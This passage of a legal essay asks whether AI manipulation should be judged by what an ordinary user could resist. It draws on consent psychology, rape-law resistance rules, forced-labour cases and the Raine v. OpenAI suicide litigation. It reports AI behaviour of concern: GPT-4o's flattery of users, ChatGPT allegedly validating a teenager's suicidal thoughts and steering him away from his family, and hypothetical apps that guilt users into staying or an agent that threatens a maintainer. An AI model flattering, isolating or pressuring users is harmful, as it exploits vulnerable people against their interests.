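The users were simulated and the models were small, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. A later case offers some support. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. However, the update affected users in general, and I know of no evidence that the model targeted susceptible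 ones.

 

### What onlookers expect

Even with good figures on who gives in, someone has to judge whether giving in was reasonable, and people tend to underestimate pressure they do not feel themselves. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) asked visitors to a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over for an experimenter to search in another room. Of 103 people, 100 did so. Most people in a separate group, who only heard about the request, thought a reasonable person would refuse. They also expected to feel freer to say no than the people who faced the request reported feeling.

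In a second experiment, the experimenter told people explicitly that they could refuse. This did not significantly reduce the number who complied or make them feel freer.

Sommers and Bohns wrote about police searches, where American courts ask whether a suspect consented voluntarily. Their result applies even more directly to a resistibility standard, because they asked the second group almost the same question a court would ask a jury. A jury that made the same mistake about a chatbot would be too quick to conclude that the user should have resisted, which would benefit the company.

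The mistake may not carry over to chatbots, because refusing a person face to face is awkward and closing an app need not be. Roghanizad and Bohns found in 2017 that people who made requests in person underestimated how many strangers would agree, while people who made them by email overestimated it. A companion chatbot falls somewhere between the two, since it communicates in text but answers at once and may seem like a friend. Researchers could test this by showing one group a chatbot's plea as they try to log off and asking another group to predict how the first will respond.

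The best-known evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest voltage. Psychiatrists who heard him describe the procedure had predicted that about one person in a thousand would go that far.

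Later research makes this contrast look less simple. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment and found that about 44 percent of volunteers obeyed to the end, with large differences between versions. When two apparent fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 people continued to the highest voltage. Gina Perry found in the archives that the experimenter often went off script to press reluctant volunteers, and that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real. Those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop.

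Some of the gap between prediction and behaviour may therefore have arisen because the psychiatrists imagined real shocks, while some of the volunteers suspected a trick. But 44 percent is still far more than one in a thousand, and when Jerry Burger repeated the early part of the procedure in a study published in 2009, 70 percent of people were willing to continue after the victim first demanded to be let out. The variation between versions matters as much as the average, because similar volunteers looked weak in some versions and firm in others. This makes it risky to infer a person's firmness from a single act of giving in.

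These findings don't establish what people ought to do, but they can correct a juror's mistaken assumptions about how people behave. A juror who assumes that almost anyone would have closed the app will see the user in case B as unusually weak, and may judge him differently after learning that most people in his position stayed. European judges can make the same mistake, because they decide for themselves how the average consumer would react.

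Courts could reduce it by admitting evidence of how ordinary people responded to the same message under similar conditions. In the Pennsylvania perjury case, Justice Eakin objected to experts who say in hindsight what a particular defendant could have resisted. Evidence about how many people gave in avoids that objection, because it describes people in general and leaves the jury to decide what to expect of the person in the case.

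## The objection that the standard blames victims

When someone gives in to an AI system and is harmed, a resistibility standard requires a court or regulator to ask what a stronger person would have done. Critics call this blaming the victim, but they may mean any of four things.

Some people who raise this objection mean that the standard insults victims. If a regulator clears the chatbot in case B because an ordinary user would have logged off, the man who stayed and lost his job will probably take the ruling to mean that he was weak.

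Other critics care more about who pays. If a reasonable person could have resisted the AI, the company owes nothing, and the users who could not resist bear the loss themselves. Many of them will be lonely, ill or very young, and they may be the least able to afford it.

The hearing can also be an ordeal for the user, even if he wins. A company that wants to show that a reasonable person would have resisted has a strong incentive to ask why he didn't delete the app or call a friend, and to read his messages aloud.

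The remaining claim is that the standard affects what companies build. Suppose the companion app's plea costs each of the thousand people it traps £20,000 and earns the company £5 million. If the company had to pay for the harm, it would owe £20 million, so it would drop the plea. If the law considers only the effect on ordinary users, the company pays nothing and keeps the plea.

A remedy can deal with some of these problems and leave others. If taxpayers compensated every injured user without a hearing, the users would not bear the loss or face cross-examination, but the company would still profit from the plea.

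### Resistance in rape law

Much of the objection's force comes from the history of rape law, because many American courts once treated a woman's resistance as part of the definition of the crime. In *Brown v. State* (1906), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin overturned a twenty-year-old man's conviction for raping a sixteen-year-old neighbour. She testified that she had screamed and tried to get away until he held his hand over her mouth and almost strangled her. The judges did not think this was enough, because they required "the most vehement exercise of every physical means or faculty" she had, for as long as the attack lasted. Other courts spoke of resistance "to the utmost".

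Judges treated resistance as evidence that the woman had not consented and that the man knew it. They also feared false accusations, which the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale had described as easy to make and hard to defend against. A similar worry about proof helps explain why English judges in duress cases prefer a recognised psychiatric condition to a claim of timidity.

The Model Penal Code of 1962 relaxed the rule. Under the Code, a man committed rape if he compelled a woman to submit by force or by threatening death, serious injury, extreme pain or kidnapping. It did not require her to fight him. The Code also created a lesser offence for a man who used "any threat that would prevent resistance by a woman of ordinary resolution". This standard closely resembles the person of reasonable firmness in the Code's duress defence, but it applies to the victim of a crime rather than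 the accused.

At the time, this benchmark widened the law, since it could cover a threat to have a woman fired. But the drafters remained suspicious of women who reported rape. They exempted husbands and generally barred prosecution unless someone reported the offence within three months.

A Pennsylvania case shows how such a benchmark can fail a victim. The state had adopted similar wording, "person of reasonable resolution". Joseph Mlinarich threatened to send a fourteen-year-old girl in his household back to juvenile detention unless she submitted to him. The trial court convicted him of rape, but an appeals court overturned the conviction. In 1988 the state's Supreme Court split evenly, which left that ruling in place. The judges who favoured upholding it distinguished an assault on the will from a threat that leaves the victim a choice, however repugnant, and their reasoning implied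 that the girl had a choice when she submitted to avoid detention.

In a 1986 article, "Rape", the law professor Susan Estrich criticized how judges imagined the reasonable woman. One of her examples was a Maryland case in which Edward Rusk took a woman's car keys late at night in a neighbourhood she did not know. The woman testified that she begged him to let her go and that he lightly choked her. An appeals court overturned his rape conviction because it did not consider her fear reasonable enough to excuse her from resisting. Maryland's highest court restored the conviction in 1981 by four votes to three, and the dissenters thought she should have resisted with more than words. Estrich called the reasonable woman these judges imagined "a real man", because she does not scare easily and fights back.

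Others objected that the rule was dangerous. A woman who fights may provoke worse violence, and many people freeze when attacked. The Supreme Court of California relied on research of this kind in *People v. Barnes* (1986), after the state legislature removed resistance from its definition of rape.

Reformers changed the law in several ways. Michigan's legislature declared in 1974 that a victim "need not resist the actor". Many legislatures also passed rape-shield laws, which limit what defence lawyers may ask about a complainant's sexual history. Under England's Sexual Offences Act 2003, jurors consider whether the complainant agreed by choice, with the freedom and capacity to choose, and whether the accused reasonably believed that she did, so the test of reasonableness now applies to the accused. Canada's Supreme Court held in *R v Ewanchuk* (1999) that a complainant who submits out of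 fear has not consented, even if her fear was unreasonable.

California kept a reasonableness test but limited the harm it could do to victims. Under *People v. Iniguez* (1994), a complainant's fear must be genuine, and it must also be reasonable unless the accused knew of the fear and took advantage of it. *Garwood* applies nearly the same rule to timid blackmail victims.

Changing the wording of rape laws did not always change what happened at trial. In 1991, Julie Horney and Cassia Spohn found that reforms in six American cities had generally had little effect on how many people reported rapes or how courts handled the cases. Prosecutors, judges and jurors still had wide discretion, so they could continue to expect resistance after the law stopped requiring it.

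### What carries over to AI

Estrich's criticism applies well to AI. A judge who has to imagine a reasonable person may imagine someone like himself, on a good day and under no pressure. In experiments, observers underestimated pressure that they didn't feel, which suggests that jurors will underestimate the pressure a chatbot puts on its users. The English and Californian reforms also offer a model, because they have courts examine what the accused knew or should have believed.

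Rape law could drop the resistance requirement because it could still prohibit sex without consent. Influence does not generally require consent, since a doctor may tell a patient to stop smoking without first asking whether he wants to hear it. A regulator who removed resistance from a rule on AI influence would need another way to separate wrongful messages from acceptable ones, and requiring the user's agreement to be influenced would rule out far too many acceptable ones.

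Resisting an AI is also usually less dangerous than resisting an attacker. A woman who fought an attacker risked her life, while the man in case B risks feeling guilty. The software maintainer in case A risks more, because the agent may carry out its threat if he refuses.

Rape trials often depend on two people's accounts of what happened in private. A chatbot company's records make it easier to prove what was said, but they also create a new risk for users, who may tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else and later find the company quoting them in its defence. A shield law for chat records would be difficult to write, because the same records are often the best evidence against the company.

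### Raine v. OpenAI

Lawsuits over deaths by suicide already raise this problem. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm, says it filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI in August 2025 for Matthew and Maria Raine. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at sixteen, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In the complaint, his parents allege that the chatbot made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

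Adam first used ChatGPT for homework. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. His parents call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

OpenAI answered the family's complaint in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*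 (2025) adds that, according to the company, he had also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

The company also argued that Adam had misused the product. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the filing, which cites terms of use that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), he says OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam.

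A defendant must be free to argue that a death had other causes, and doing so does not in itself blame the person who died. If ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, that is relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care, but a jury would also want to know what the chatbot said in between.

The argument about Adam's earlier risk factors helps OpenAI on causation but may hurt it on knowledge, because the company's evidence is that Adam described those risks to ChatGPT. If a court treated what users tell a system as known to its provider, the same messages would help show that OpenAI was on notice.

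The misuse argument comes closest to blaming the teenager. Any provider of a general chatbot should expect suicidal teenagers to talk to it about suicide, and OpenAI's ban on such use suggests that the company did expect it. Adults who evade a safety feature for a bet may fairly bear some responsibility for the result, but it is much harder to say that of a boy in a suicidal crisis.

Abolishing resistibility standards would not keep a victim's conduct out of court, because OpenAI's reported defence does not depend on one. California juries can reduce damages by the share of fault they assign to the injured person, even in product liability cases. A resistibility standard would add the question of whether an ordinary person could have withstood the chatbot. If a judge chose that person's traits as English judges do in duress cases, Adam's age would count, and depression might count as a recognised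 condition. That would put him in a stronger position than the lonely man in case B.

### Coercion without a threat

Edelson describes what happened to Adam as "essentially more like coercion". He told McHugh, in *When The AI Says To Kill*, that the chatbot validated and then intensified what people said, until it pushed them into doing things they would not otherwise have done. McHugh compares the chatbot to a domestic abuser or a cult leader. In one exchange from the court filing, Adam said his brother was his best friend. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let others see, while it had seen everything and was still there.

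By its plain definition, coercion requires a threat, and that reply contains none. Manipulation is a better word if the allegations are true, and undue influence is a closer legal comparison than duress. Adam Kunz, a scholar of cults and coercion whom McHugh interviewed, objects that legal coercion requires intent, which he thinks AI cannot yet have. But the Raines are suing for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, and they can win on negligence by showing that the company was careless, even if no one intended to coerce their son.

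Other families have brought similar claims. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve of them, including the Raines', and recommended that they proceed in that city. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' motion discussed eight cases, five of which involved the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into intense delusions he had shared with it.

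By 1 December 2026, the coordinated group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newest plaintiffs include Charbel Habib, whose fifteen-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. The families' allegations remain unproven, and the two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, OpenAI may avoid strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful. Families relying on negligence would need to prove that OpenAI was careless.

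Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states also allege that it used flattery and imitated human emotion to build dependency. A state that sues over a misleading promise can focus on what the company said and knew, so the hearing need not examine a dead teenager's character. Such a case also costs the bereaved family nothing, though it may not compensate them.

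### When suicide breaks the chain of causation

A defendant is legally responsible for a death only if their conduct caused it. A free, deliberate and informed act by the victim usually breaks what lawyers call the chain of causation. For a long time, many courts treated suicide as such an act.

Courts now sometimes hold a defendant liable for a person's suicide. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory accident had left a man severely depressed, and he took his own life almost six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death because the depression had impaired his capacity to make a reasoned choice. The court did not have to decide whether a more resilient man would have survived the same illness.

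California's older rule is closer to a resistibility standard. Under an appeals court's decision in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a defendant whose negligence leaves someone with a mental condition may be liable for that person's suicide if the condition produces an impulse the person cannot control. A person who still understands what suicide is and can control the impulse breaks the chain of causation by acting on it. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the distress need only have been a substantial factor in the suicide.

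A family suing a chatbot company for negligence may therefore face an argument about resistance even if no legislature adopts a resistibility standard for AI. Under *Tate*, the court considers the actual person, which is kinder than comparing them with someone of ordinary firmness. But lawyers still argue over whether the person who died could have resisted.

Massachusetts prosecuted Michelle Carter after she urged her boyfriend to kill himself. In 2016, the state's highest court allowed the case to proceed, reasoning that her pressure had overwhelmed whatever willpower the eighteen-year-old had to cope with his depression. His vulnerability helped explain how her words could have caused his death, but it did not excuse her. A court later sentenced her to fifteen months in prison. Edelson uses her case to argue that a company should not escape responsibility for encouragement that would make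 a person liable.

The Law Commission of England and Wales has been considering suicides that follow domestic abuse. The summary of its *Homicide Offences* says that such deaths are more common than killings by an intimate partner, but that prosecutors have rarely won homicide convictions for them. One difficulty is that a court may treat the suicide as an independent act. Another is that defendants can use the victim's earlier mental health problems to play down the abuse. OpenAI's argument about Adam's risk factors somewhat resembles this, though an honest defendant may also need to raise such a history.

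A recent trial shows how hard it is to tell these uses apart. In April 2026 a jury acquitted a man named Trybus of manslaughter after his wife's suicide. According to Counsel's *Domestic abuse induced suicide*, he explained her allegations of violence by saying she was unstable and probably had post-traumatic stress disorder from earlier crimes she had witnessed. The article calls this explanation fanciful. Jurors do not give reasons, so the acquittal does not establish that they believed it. They may have doubted that the prosecution had proved its case.

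The Law Commission's consultation on homicide offences asked the public about creating a new offence of controlling or coercive behaviour that "contributes to the death by suicide of the victim", and about treating such a death as a reason for a longer sentence. The new offence would build on section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 and still require a causal link between the abuse and the death. The Commission wants more evidence before it recommends anything, and some of the people it consulted warned that other countries have not always enforced similar offences effectively.

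Section 76 applies to people in an intimate or family relationship, so it would not cover a chatbot, but it shows how a law can include an objective standard without comparing the victim to anybody. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, and the abuser must have known, or ought to have known, that it would. The abuser "ought to know" whatever a reasonable person with the same information would know.

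### Judging the message instead of the user

Defenders of a resistibility standard can reply that it need not judge victims. A building inspector tests a handrail by hanging a standard weight on it. If a heavier man later falls through a rail that passed, the test does not imply that he did anything wrong. Similarly, a regulator could use the ordinary user to measure how hard a chatbot is to resist. English blackmail law already uses the ordinary person this way when a threat fails.

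This answers the charge of insult well, provided that lawmakers word the standard carefully. "Reasonable firmness" sounds like praise, so a user who falls short of it will feel criticized. A rule about whether a message would keep a typical lonely user online against his wishes measures much the same thing without implying that he should have been braver.

The reply also helps with the ordeal of a hearing when a regulator brings the case, because the regulator can test the plea on volunteers and no injured user has to give evidence. It helps less in a private lawsuit, because the user must still prove that the plea harmed him, and the company may question him about the rest of his life to suggest another cause.

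This reply does not address the harm to vulnerable people or the incentives of developers. If a stair rail passes an inspector's weight test but gives way under a heavier man, the man still falls. If a tenth of the people who use the stairs weigh more than the test weight, the builder should have installed a stronger rail.

### Responsible adults

Another reply is that expecting nothing of users would also insult them. P. F. Strawson argued in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that we normally treat one another as people who can answer for what they do, but sometimes regard a person as an object of treatment or management instead. A law that assumed no adult could be expected to close an app would treat everyone in the second way. Many people who have struggled with depression or addiction would dislike this more than a standard that expects something of them.

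A developer that had to pay whenever a vulnerable user came to harm might end every conversation about despair, or refuse accounts to people who mention a psychiatric diagnosis. Some vulnerable users would then lose a source of frank information or a place to talk. Eugene Volokh, a constitutional scholar who filed a brief supporting the chatbot company Character.AI in another case involving a teenager's suicide, argues that the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information as well as to share it. A judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence, McHugh reports, and the company agreed in January 2026 to settle several lawsuits on undisclosed terms.

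So the reply answers the objection that the standard insults victims, and it complicates the claim about incentives, since liability can lead developers to exclude people as well as protect them. But it only partly justifies leaving losses with vulnerable users. An adult who knowingly takes a risk can fairly bear some of the loss, but someone a company has worn down over a hundred nights has not chosen the risk in the same way. The argument hardly applies to a sixteen-year-old, and it does not excuse the influencer.

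The *Mlinarich* case shows how easily a judge can mistake a frightened child's submission for a decision and believe that he is respecting her choice.

### Reactions nobody could foresee

Developers have a fairer complaint about being blamed for freak reactions. Suppose a chatbot recites a cheerful poem, and a user takes it as a message from his dead brother and gives away his savings. If he had told the chatbot nothing about his brother or his state of mind, no reasonable precaution would have prevented this. Making the company pay would make later chatbots safer only by discouraging ordinary output such as poems. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a lawsuit over a mass shooting, saying it could not have known what the user planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

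This reply answers the claim about incentives in such cases and gives a reason not to place the whole loss on the developer. But it supports a limit based on foreseeability, not resistibility. A rare reaction can still be easy to foresee. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. No developer could call this group unforeseeable, even though most users are not in it.

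Tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, has a rule that softens the benchmark further. A defendant who wrongfully injures someone usually has to pay for the full extent of the injury, even if the victim's unusually thin skull made it worse. A court could judge whether a chatbot's message was wrongful by the standard of an ordinary user, then compensate an unusually fragile user for all the harm it did him. That would help vulnerable people, but only when the message failed the ordinary test. The man in case B would get nothing if most people could have logged off.

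### Separating liability from blame

The last reply is that a court can decide who pays without deciding who deserves criticism. Employers in many countries compensate injured workers without either side having to prove fault. In *Corr*, the House of Lords could hold the employer liable without condemning the man who died, although the judges found it hard to ignore his conduct entirely. Lord Scott would have reduced the damages by 20 percent because the suicide was partly the man's own decision, but the majority made no reduction.

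Separating what the company could have foreseen from whether the user should have resisted also protects a user who loses his case. A judge can find that the company could not have foreseen his reaction without suggesting that he should have been stronger. This answers the objection that the standard insults victims, and it shows how the law could stop leaving vulnerable people to bear the losses. If the company pays, it also has a reason to change its product.

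Defenders of the standard can't claim the second benefit while making irresistibility a condition of compensation. If the man in case B receives nothing because an ordinary user would have logged off, he still bears the loss of his wages, however kindly the decision is explained. The reply better supports using the standard selectively. A legislature could require proof that ordinary people would have given in for a heavy fine or a prison sentence, where the accused needs fair warning, and let injured users recover their losses on easier terms. A jury could then find a company liable for a teenager's death without deciding how well he should have been able to resist.

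## Where to draw the line

If a law requires proof that ordinary people would have given in, the legislature must decide whom to count, over what period, and how many have to give in. The next three examples use invented figures to illustrate how much depends on these choices.

### A susceptible minority

Suppose a companion app sends the same message to 1,000,000 users. Of these, 980,000 have an ordinary social life, and the message leads 0.2 percent of them, or 1,960 people, into serious harm, such as losing a job. The other 20,000 are isolated, and the message leads 20 percent of them, or 4,000 people, into the same harm.

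More than 99 percent of users resist the message, so it passes any test based on the average user. Yet it harms 5,960 people, two-thirds of whom are among the 2 percent of users who are isolated. Whether it passes therefore depends on which group a regulator examines. For the last row of the table, suppose that 2,000 of the isolated users get the message after midnight and that 1,200 of them are harmed.

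| Group | People | Harmed | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000,000 | 5,960 | 0.6% |
| Users with an ordinary social life | 980,000 | 1,960 | 0.2% |
| Isolated users | 20,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| Isolated users who get the message after midnight | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |

The company did the same thing in every row. Its record is far worse when only isolated users are counted, but four in five of them still resisted, so the company would win under a rule based on what most members of the group do. It would lose only in the last row. Sending the message to everybody helps the company, as it does under the EU's group-average test.

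A company can also improve its average without making anyone safer. If the app gains 9 million users with ordinary social lives, the message harms another 18,000 people. That quadruples the number of victims, but the share of users harmed falls from 0.6 to 0.24 percent.

A limit on the number of victims, rather than the percentage, creates the opposite problem, because a small company could send the same message and stay under it. It would be better to apply the limit to the percentage harmed in the worst-affected group that the company could reasonably have identified, and to use the number of victims to decide how serious the breach was. Requiring that the company could reasonably have identified the group would stop it from being narrowed to one person.

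### Repetition

Suppose a user has a 1 percent chance of giving in to a plea each day. On any given day he will almost certainly resist, but the chance that he resists for 100 days in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Out of 100 users like him, about 63 will have given in at least once by then.

This calculation assumes that what happens on one day doesn't affect his chance of giving in on the next. If the plea wears him down and his daily chance of giving in doubles to 2 percent after the first thirty days, he has an 18 percent chance of holding out for all 100. If he gets bored with the plea and the daily chance halves instead, he has a 52 percent chance of holding out.

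The 1 percent may also be an average over users who differ. Perhaps one user in a hundred gives in every day and the other ninety-nine never do. The company's daily figures would be the same as if every user had a 1 percent chance of giving in each day, but after 100 days 99 percent of users would never have given in. A regulator has to follow individual users over time to tell the two situations apart.

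All of this matters more when giving in does more harm. One late night in 100 days does little harm, but a single ruinous loan is enough to harm a borrower seriously.

### Tailoring

A sales assistant like the one in case C may have ten different appeals, each with a 5 percent chance of working on a given person. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 40 percent.

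This again assumes independence. If the ten appeals were all versions of one guilt trip and worked on the same people, trying all of them would sway only 5 percent. If each worked on different people, with no overlap, together they would sway 50 percent.

An assistant that can predict which appeal suits which person can send each user a single message instead of trying all ten, and the company's records will show no sign of a campaign. If a regulator tries one of those messages on randomly chosen volunteers, nineteen out of twenty will resist it. A fair test has to let the assistant choose the appeal for each volunteer, using the same kind of information it has about real users.

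### Message, conversation or relationship

The last two examples raise the question of what a court should judge. Single messages are the easiest for a developer to check in advance, but a court that judged only single messages would approve both the daily plea and the ten appeals. Judging whole conversations would catch ten appeals made in one evening but miss a plea repeated on a hundred nights. It would also give the company a reason to split up long conversations.

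Judging the whole relationship would catch both. But most exchanges between a user and a companion app are harmless, and the company needs a way to know when a plea that was acceptable in the first week became unlawful.

*United States of America v. Mohamed Toure; Denise Cros-Toure* (Elrod, 2020), a federal appeals court decision in a forced-labour case, describes how a couple in Texas took in a girl from Guinea, aged about nine or ten, and made her work in their home without pay for sixteen years. They beat her, kept her out of school and let her visa expire. Mohamed Toure tried to have his conduct divided up, arguing that his own involvement was "episodic" and that his punishments were spread too thinly over the sixteen years to form a scheme or pattern.

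The court disagreed. Toure had once shaved the girl's head because his wife disliked her hair. That alone would hardly force anyone to work for years, but the judges treated it as part of a pattern of abuse that kept her obedient. The statute made this easier because it expressly covers a "scheme, plan, or pattern" intended to make a person believe she will suffer serious harm if she doesn't work.

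Lawmakers could use similar words for AI, though a hundred friendly messages are harder to recognise as a pattern than sixteen years of cruelty. One solution is to judge a company over the same period it uses to measure success. If it chooses messages by how long users stay subscribed over three months, it would have little reason to object to a regulator examining the same three months. A company that measured success only over single evenings would need a different rule, because otherwise it could avoid scrutiny of its longer-term effects by not measuring them.

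### A moving benchmark

Even if everyone agrees on the group and the period, a resistibility standard will forbid more as AI becomes more persuasive, without any change in its wording, because people will be able to resist less of AI's influence. This protects users. It also protects companies with less persuasive products, because the standard restricts their more persuasive competitors first. It could hurt honest persuaders, such as the developer of a health assistant that has become extremely good at explaining why people should stop smoking.

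Supporters of two convicted Americans say something like this has already happened. Nicole Daedone founded OneTaste, a company that sold sexual wellness courses, and Rachel Cherwitz was its head of sales. A jury convicted them of conspiring to obtain forced labour from employees. The Department of Justice said the two had used economic, sexual and psychological abuse, surveillance and indoctrination. The department's *Onetaste Founder Nicole Daedone Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison* gives Cherwitz's sentence as 78 months.

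The National Law Review's *When Persuasion Becomes a Crime* (2026), an opinion article siding with the defendants, argues that the more deeply Daedone's ideas changed people, the more criminal her conduct became. It also calls the prosecution's reasoning circular. Prosecutors said the employees had not been in a psychological state to consider leaving. If jurors gave the reasonable person the same state of mind, she could not have left either, and the test would never protect a defendant whose influence had worked. One witness testified that she had been happy at OneTaste and that her happiness was part of the brainwashing. On that view, it is hard to imagine how her testimony could have helped the defendants.

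The circularity complaint is a good one if jurors start with a person whom the defendants have already changed, but much weaker if they start with an ordinary newcomer and ask what the defendants' conduct would have done to her, as Lord Taylor did in the English child-cruelty case *Emery*. The claim that persuasiveness itself became the crime is overstated, because the statute also requires serious harm, or a threat or scheme involving it, and requires that the defendant act knowingly.

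The benchmark can move the other way too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the law forbids any plea that more than 10 percent of users cannot refuse, and that 30 percent cannot refuse a certain plea. Schools then teach people to recognise guilt trips. The share who cannot refuse the plea falls to 5 percent among most users but stays at 30 percent among the 2 percent of users who are isolated. The overall rate is now 5.5 percent, which makes the plea legal.

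The company gains from this, although taxpayers paid for the lessons. Users who learned to resist are safer from the old plea, but the company may now try stronger ones, up to the limit of what a reasonable person could resist. The isolated users lose their protection even though they have not changed.

A benchmark fixed at the date a law passes would be hard to apply later, because nobody in 2036 will be able to test a message on people as they were in 2026. It would be more practical to keep a message unlawful once a regulator has found it harmful enough to ban, unless the company can show that even the most susceptible users have learned to resist it. This could leave a few mistaken bans from the technology's early years in place, but that seems a fairly minor drawback, since a company rarely needs a guilt trip for any honest purpose.

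### Fair notice and the forced-labour cases

American judges can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets police, prosecutors and juries enforce it arbitrarily. Defendants have repeatedly made this argument against the forced-labour statute, whose standard is what would compel a reasonable person of the victim's background and circumstances.

The dispute goes back to *United States v. Kozminski*, a 1988 Supreme Court case in which prosecutors accused a farming family of holding two men with intellectual disabilities in servitude. The government wanted "involuntary servitude" to include any pressure that, from the victim's point of view, left no tolerable alternative to working. Its lawyers conceded that under this definition, a parent could be guilty for threatening to withdraw affection from an adult child who refused to work in the family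 business.

The judges rejected this reading, partly because it made guilt depend on the victim's state of mind. They limited the crime to physical and legal coercion. But they still let jurors consider the victim's weaknesses when deciding whether such coercion could have worked. They said that a child allowed to go home only by walking through a strange area in the dark might be physically coerced into staying, although a competent adult would not be.

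Congress passed the forced-labour statute in 2000 to cover subtler pressure, and added the reasonable-person definition in 2008. Dreiband, Maugeri and colleagues explain in *Brief for the United States as Appellee* that the definition was meant to address the Supreme Court's worry about a subjective test.

In *Toure*, the couple argued on appeal that the definition was still too vague. They suggested it could threaten employers, people who train soldiers, and a parent who tells a child to put away his Legos or lose them for three days. The court rejected the challenge without deciding whether the definition is clear enough. Because the Toures had not raised the point at trial, they had to show an error that was obvious under existing law, and no court had held the definition unconstitutional.

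Dreiband and colleagues also answered the argument directly. They argued that people whose conduct a law plainly covers cannot complain that it might be unclear when applied to someone else, and that beating a servant who failed to make breakfast is far from a borderline case.

An earlier court did decide the question, though for a version of the statute without the 2008 definition. In *United States of America v. Elnora M. Calimlim and Jefferson N. Calimlim*, Wood (2008) upheld the convictions of two doctors who had hidden a Filipina housekeeper in their home for nineteen years and warned her that she could be deported. The judges relied heavily on the requirement that defendants know what they are doing. They also distinguished the case from that of an employer who tells staff to contribute to their health insurance or lose it, because those workers could quit and find other jobs and the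 housekeeper could not.

A knowledge requirement would likewise protect AI companies that could not have known how their messages were affecting users. The distinction about quitting is less useful, because the two sides would dispute whether the user in case B could quit.

The OneTaste defendants' lawyers went further than the Toures. In *Motion to Dismiss Portions of the Indictment*, Bonjean, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compared the reasonable person to an abstraction the Supreme Court had rejected in *Johnson v. United States*. That case concerned a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for violent felonies. Judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime and decide whether it carried a serious risk of injury, whatever the defendant had actually done. They had no agreed way to identify the ordinary case and no clear threshold for the risk. The Supreme Court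 (2015) distinguished applying an imprecise standard to real facts from applying it to "a judge-imagined abstraction".

A resistibility standard has both kinds of uncertainty, because jurors have to estimate how hard an imagined person would have found it to refuse, and then decide how hard it must be to meet the standard. The comparison with the ordinary case of a crime only partly fits, though, because in a forced-labour trial the threats and circumstances are real and only the person responding to them is imagined. Researchers can also test a chatbot's message on volunteers, which gives a court better evidence than judges had about the ordinary case of a crime.

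Bonjean and colleagues make a stronger argument when they quote Justice William Brennan's separate opinion in *Kozminski*. Brennan thought that a test of intolerable alternatives would be "hopelessly subjective" if it relied on the victim's view, and would give prosecutors and juries "open-ended authority" if it relied on a reasonable person's. In 2008 Congress chose the reasonable person's view, which avoids the first criticism but not the second. The OneTaste trial went ahead despite the motion, and the defendants have since filed a notice of appeal, so another appeals court may have to consider the argument.

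### Percentages, examples and individual cases

Drafters could reduce the vagueness by setting a percentage. A law might forbid any message that keeps more than 5 percent of departing users online against their wishes. Companies would know the limit and could test messages against it before release.

The invented app at the start would be hard to test. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only about twenty isolated people, and about six of the 1,000 would come to harm, though by chance that number could easily be two or eleven. No ethics committee would let researchers make volunteers lose their jobs, so they would have to measure something milder and guess at the rest. A single percentage also ignores how bad the harm is. The rule would forbid a message that wastes ten minutes of 6 percent of users' time but allow one that ruins 1 percent of them.

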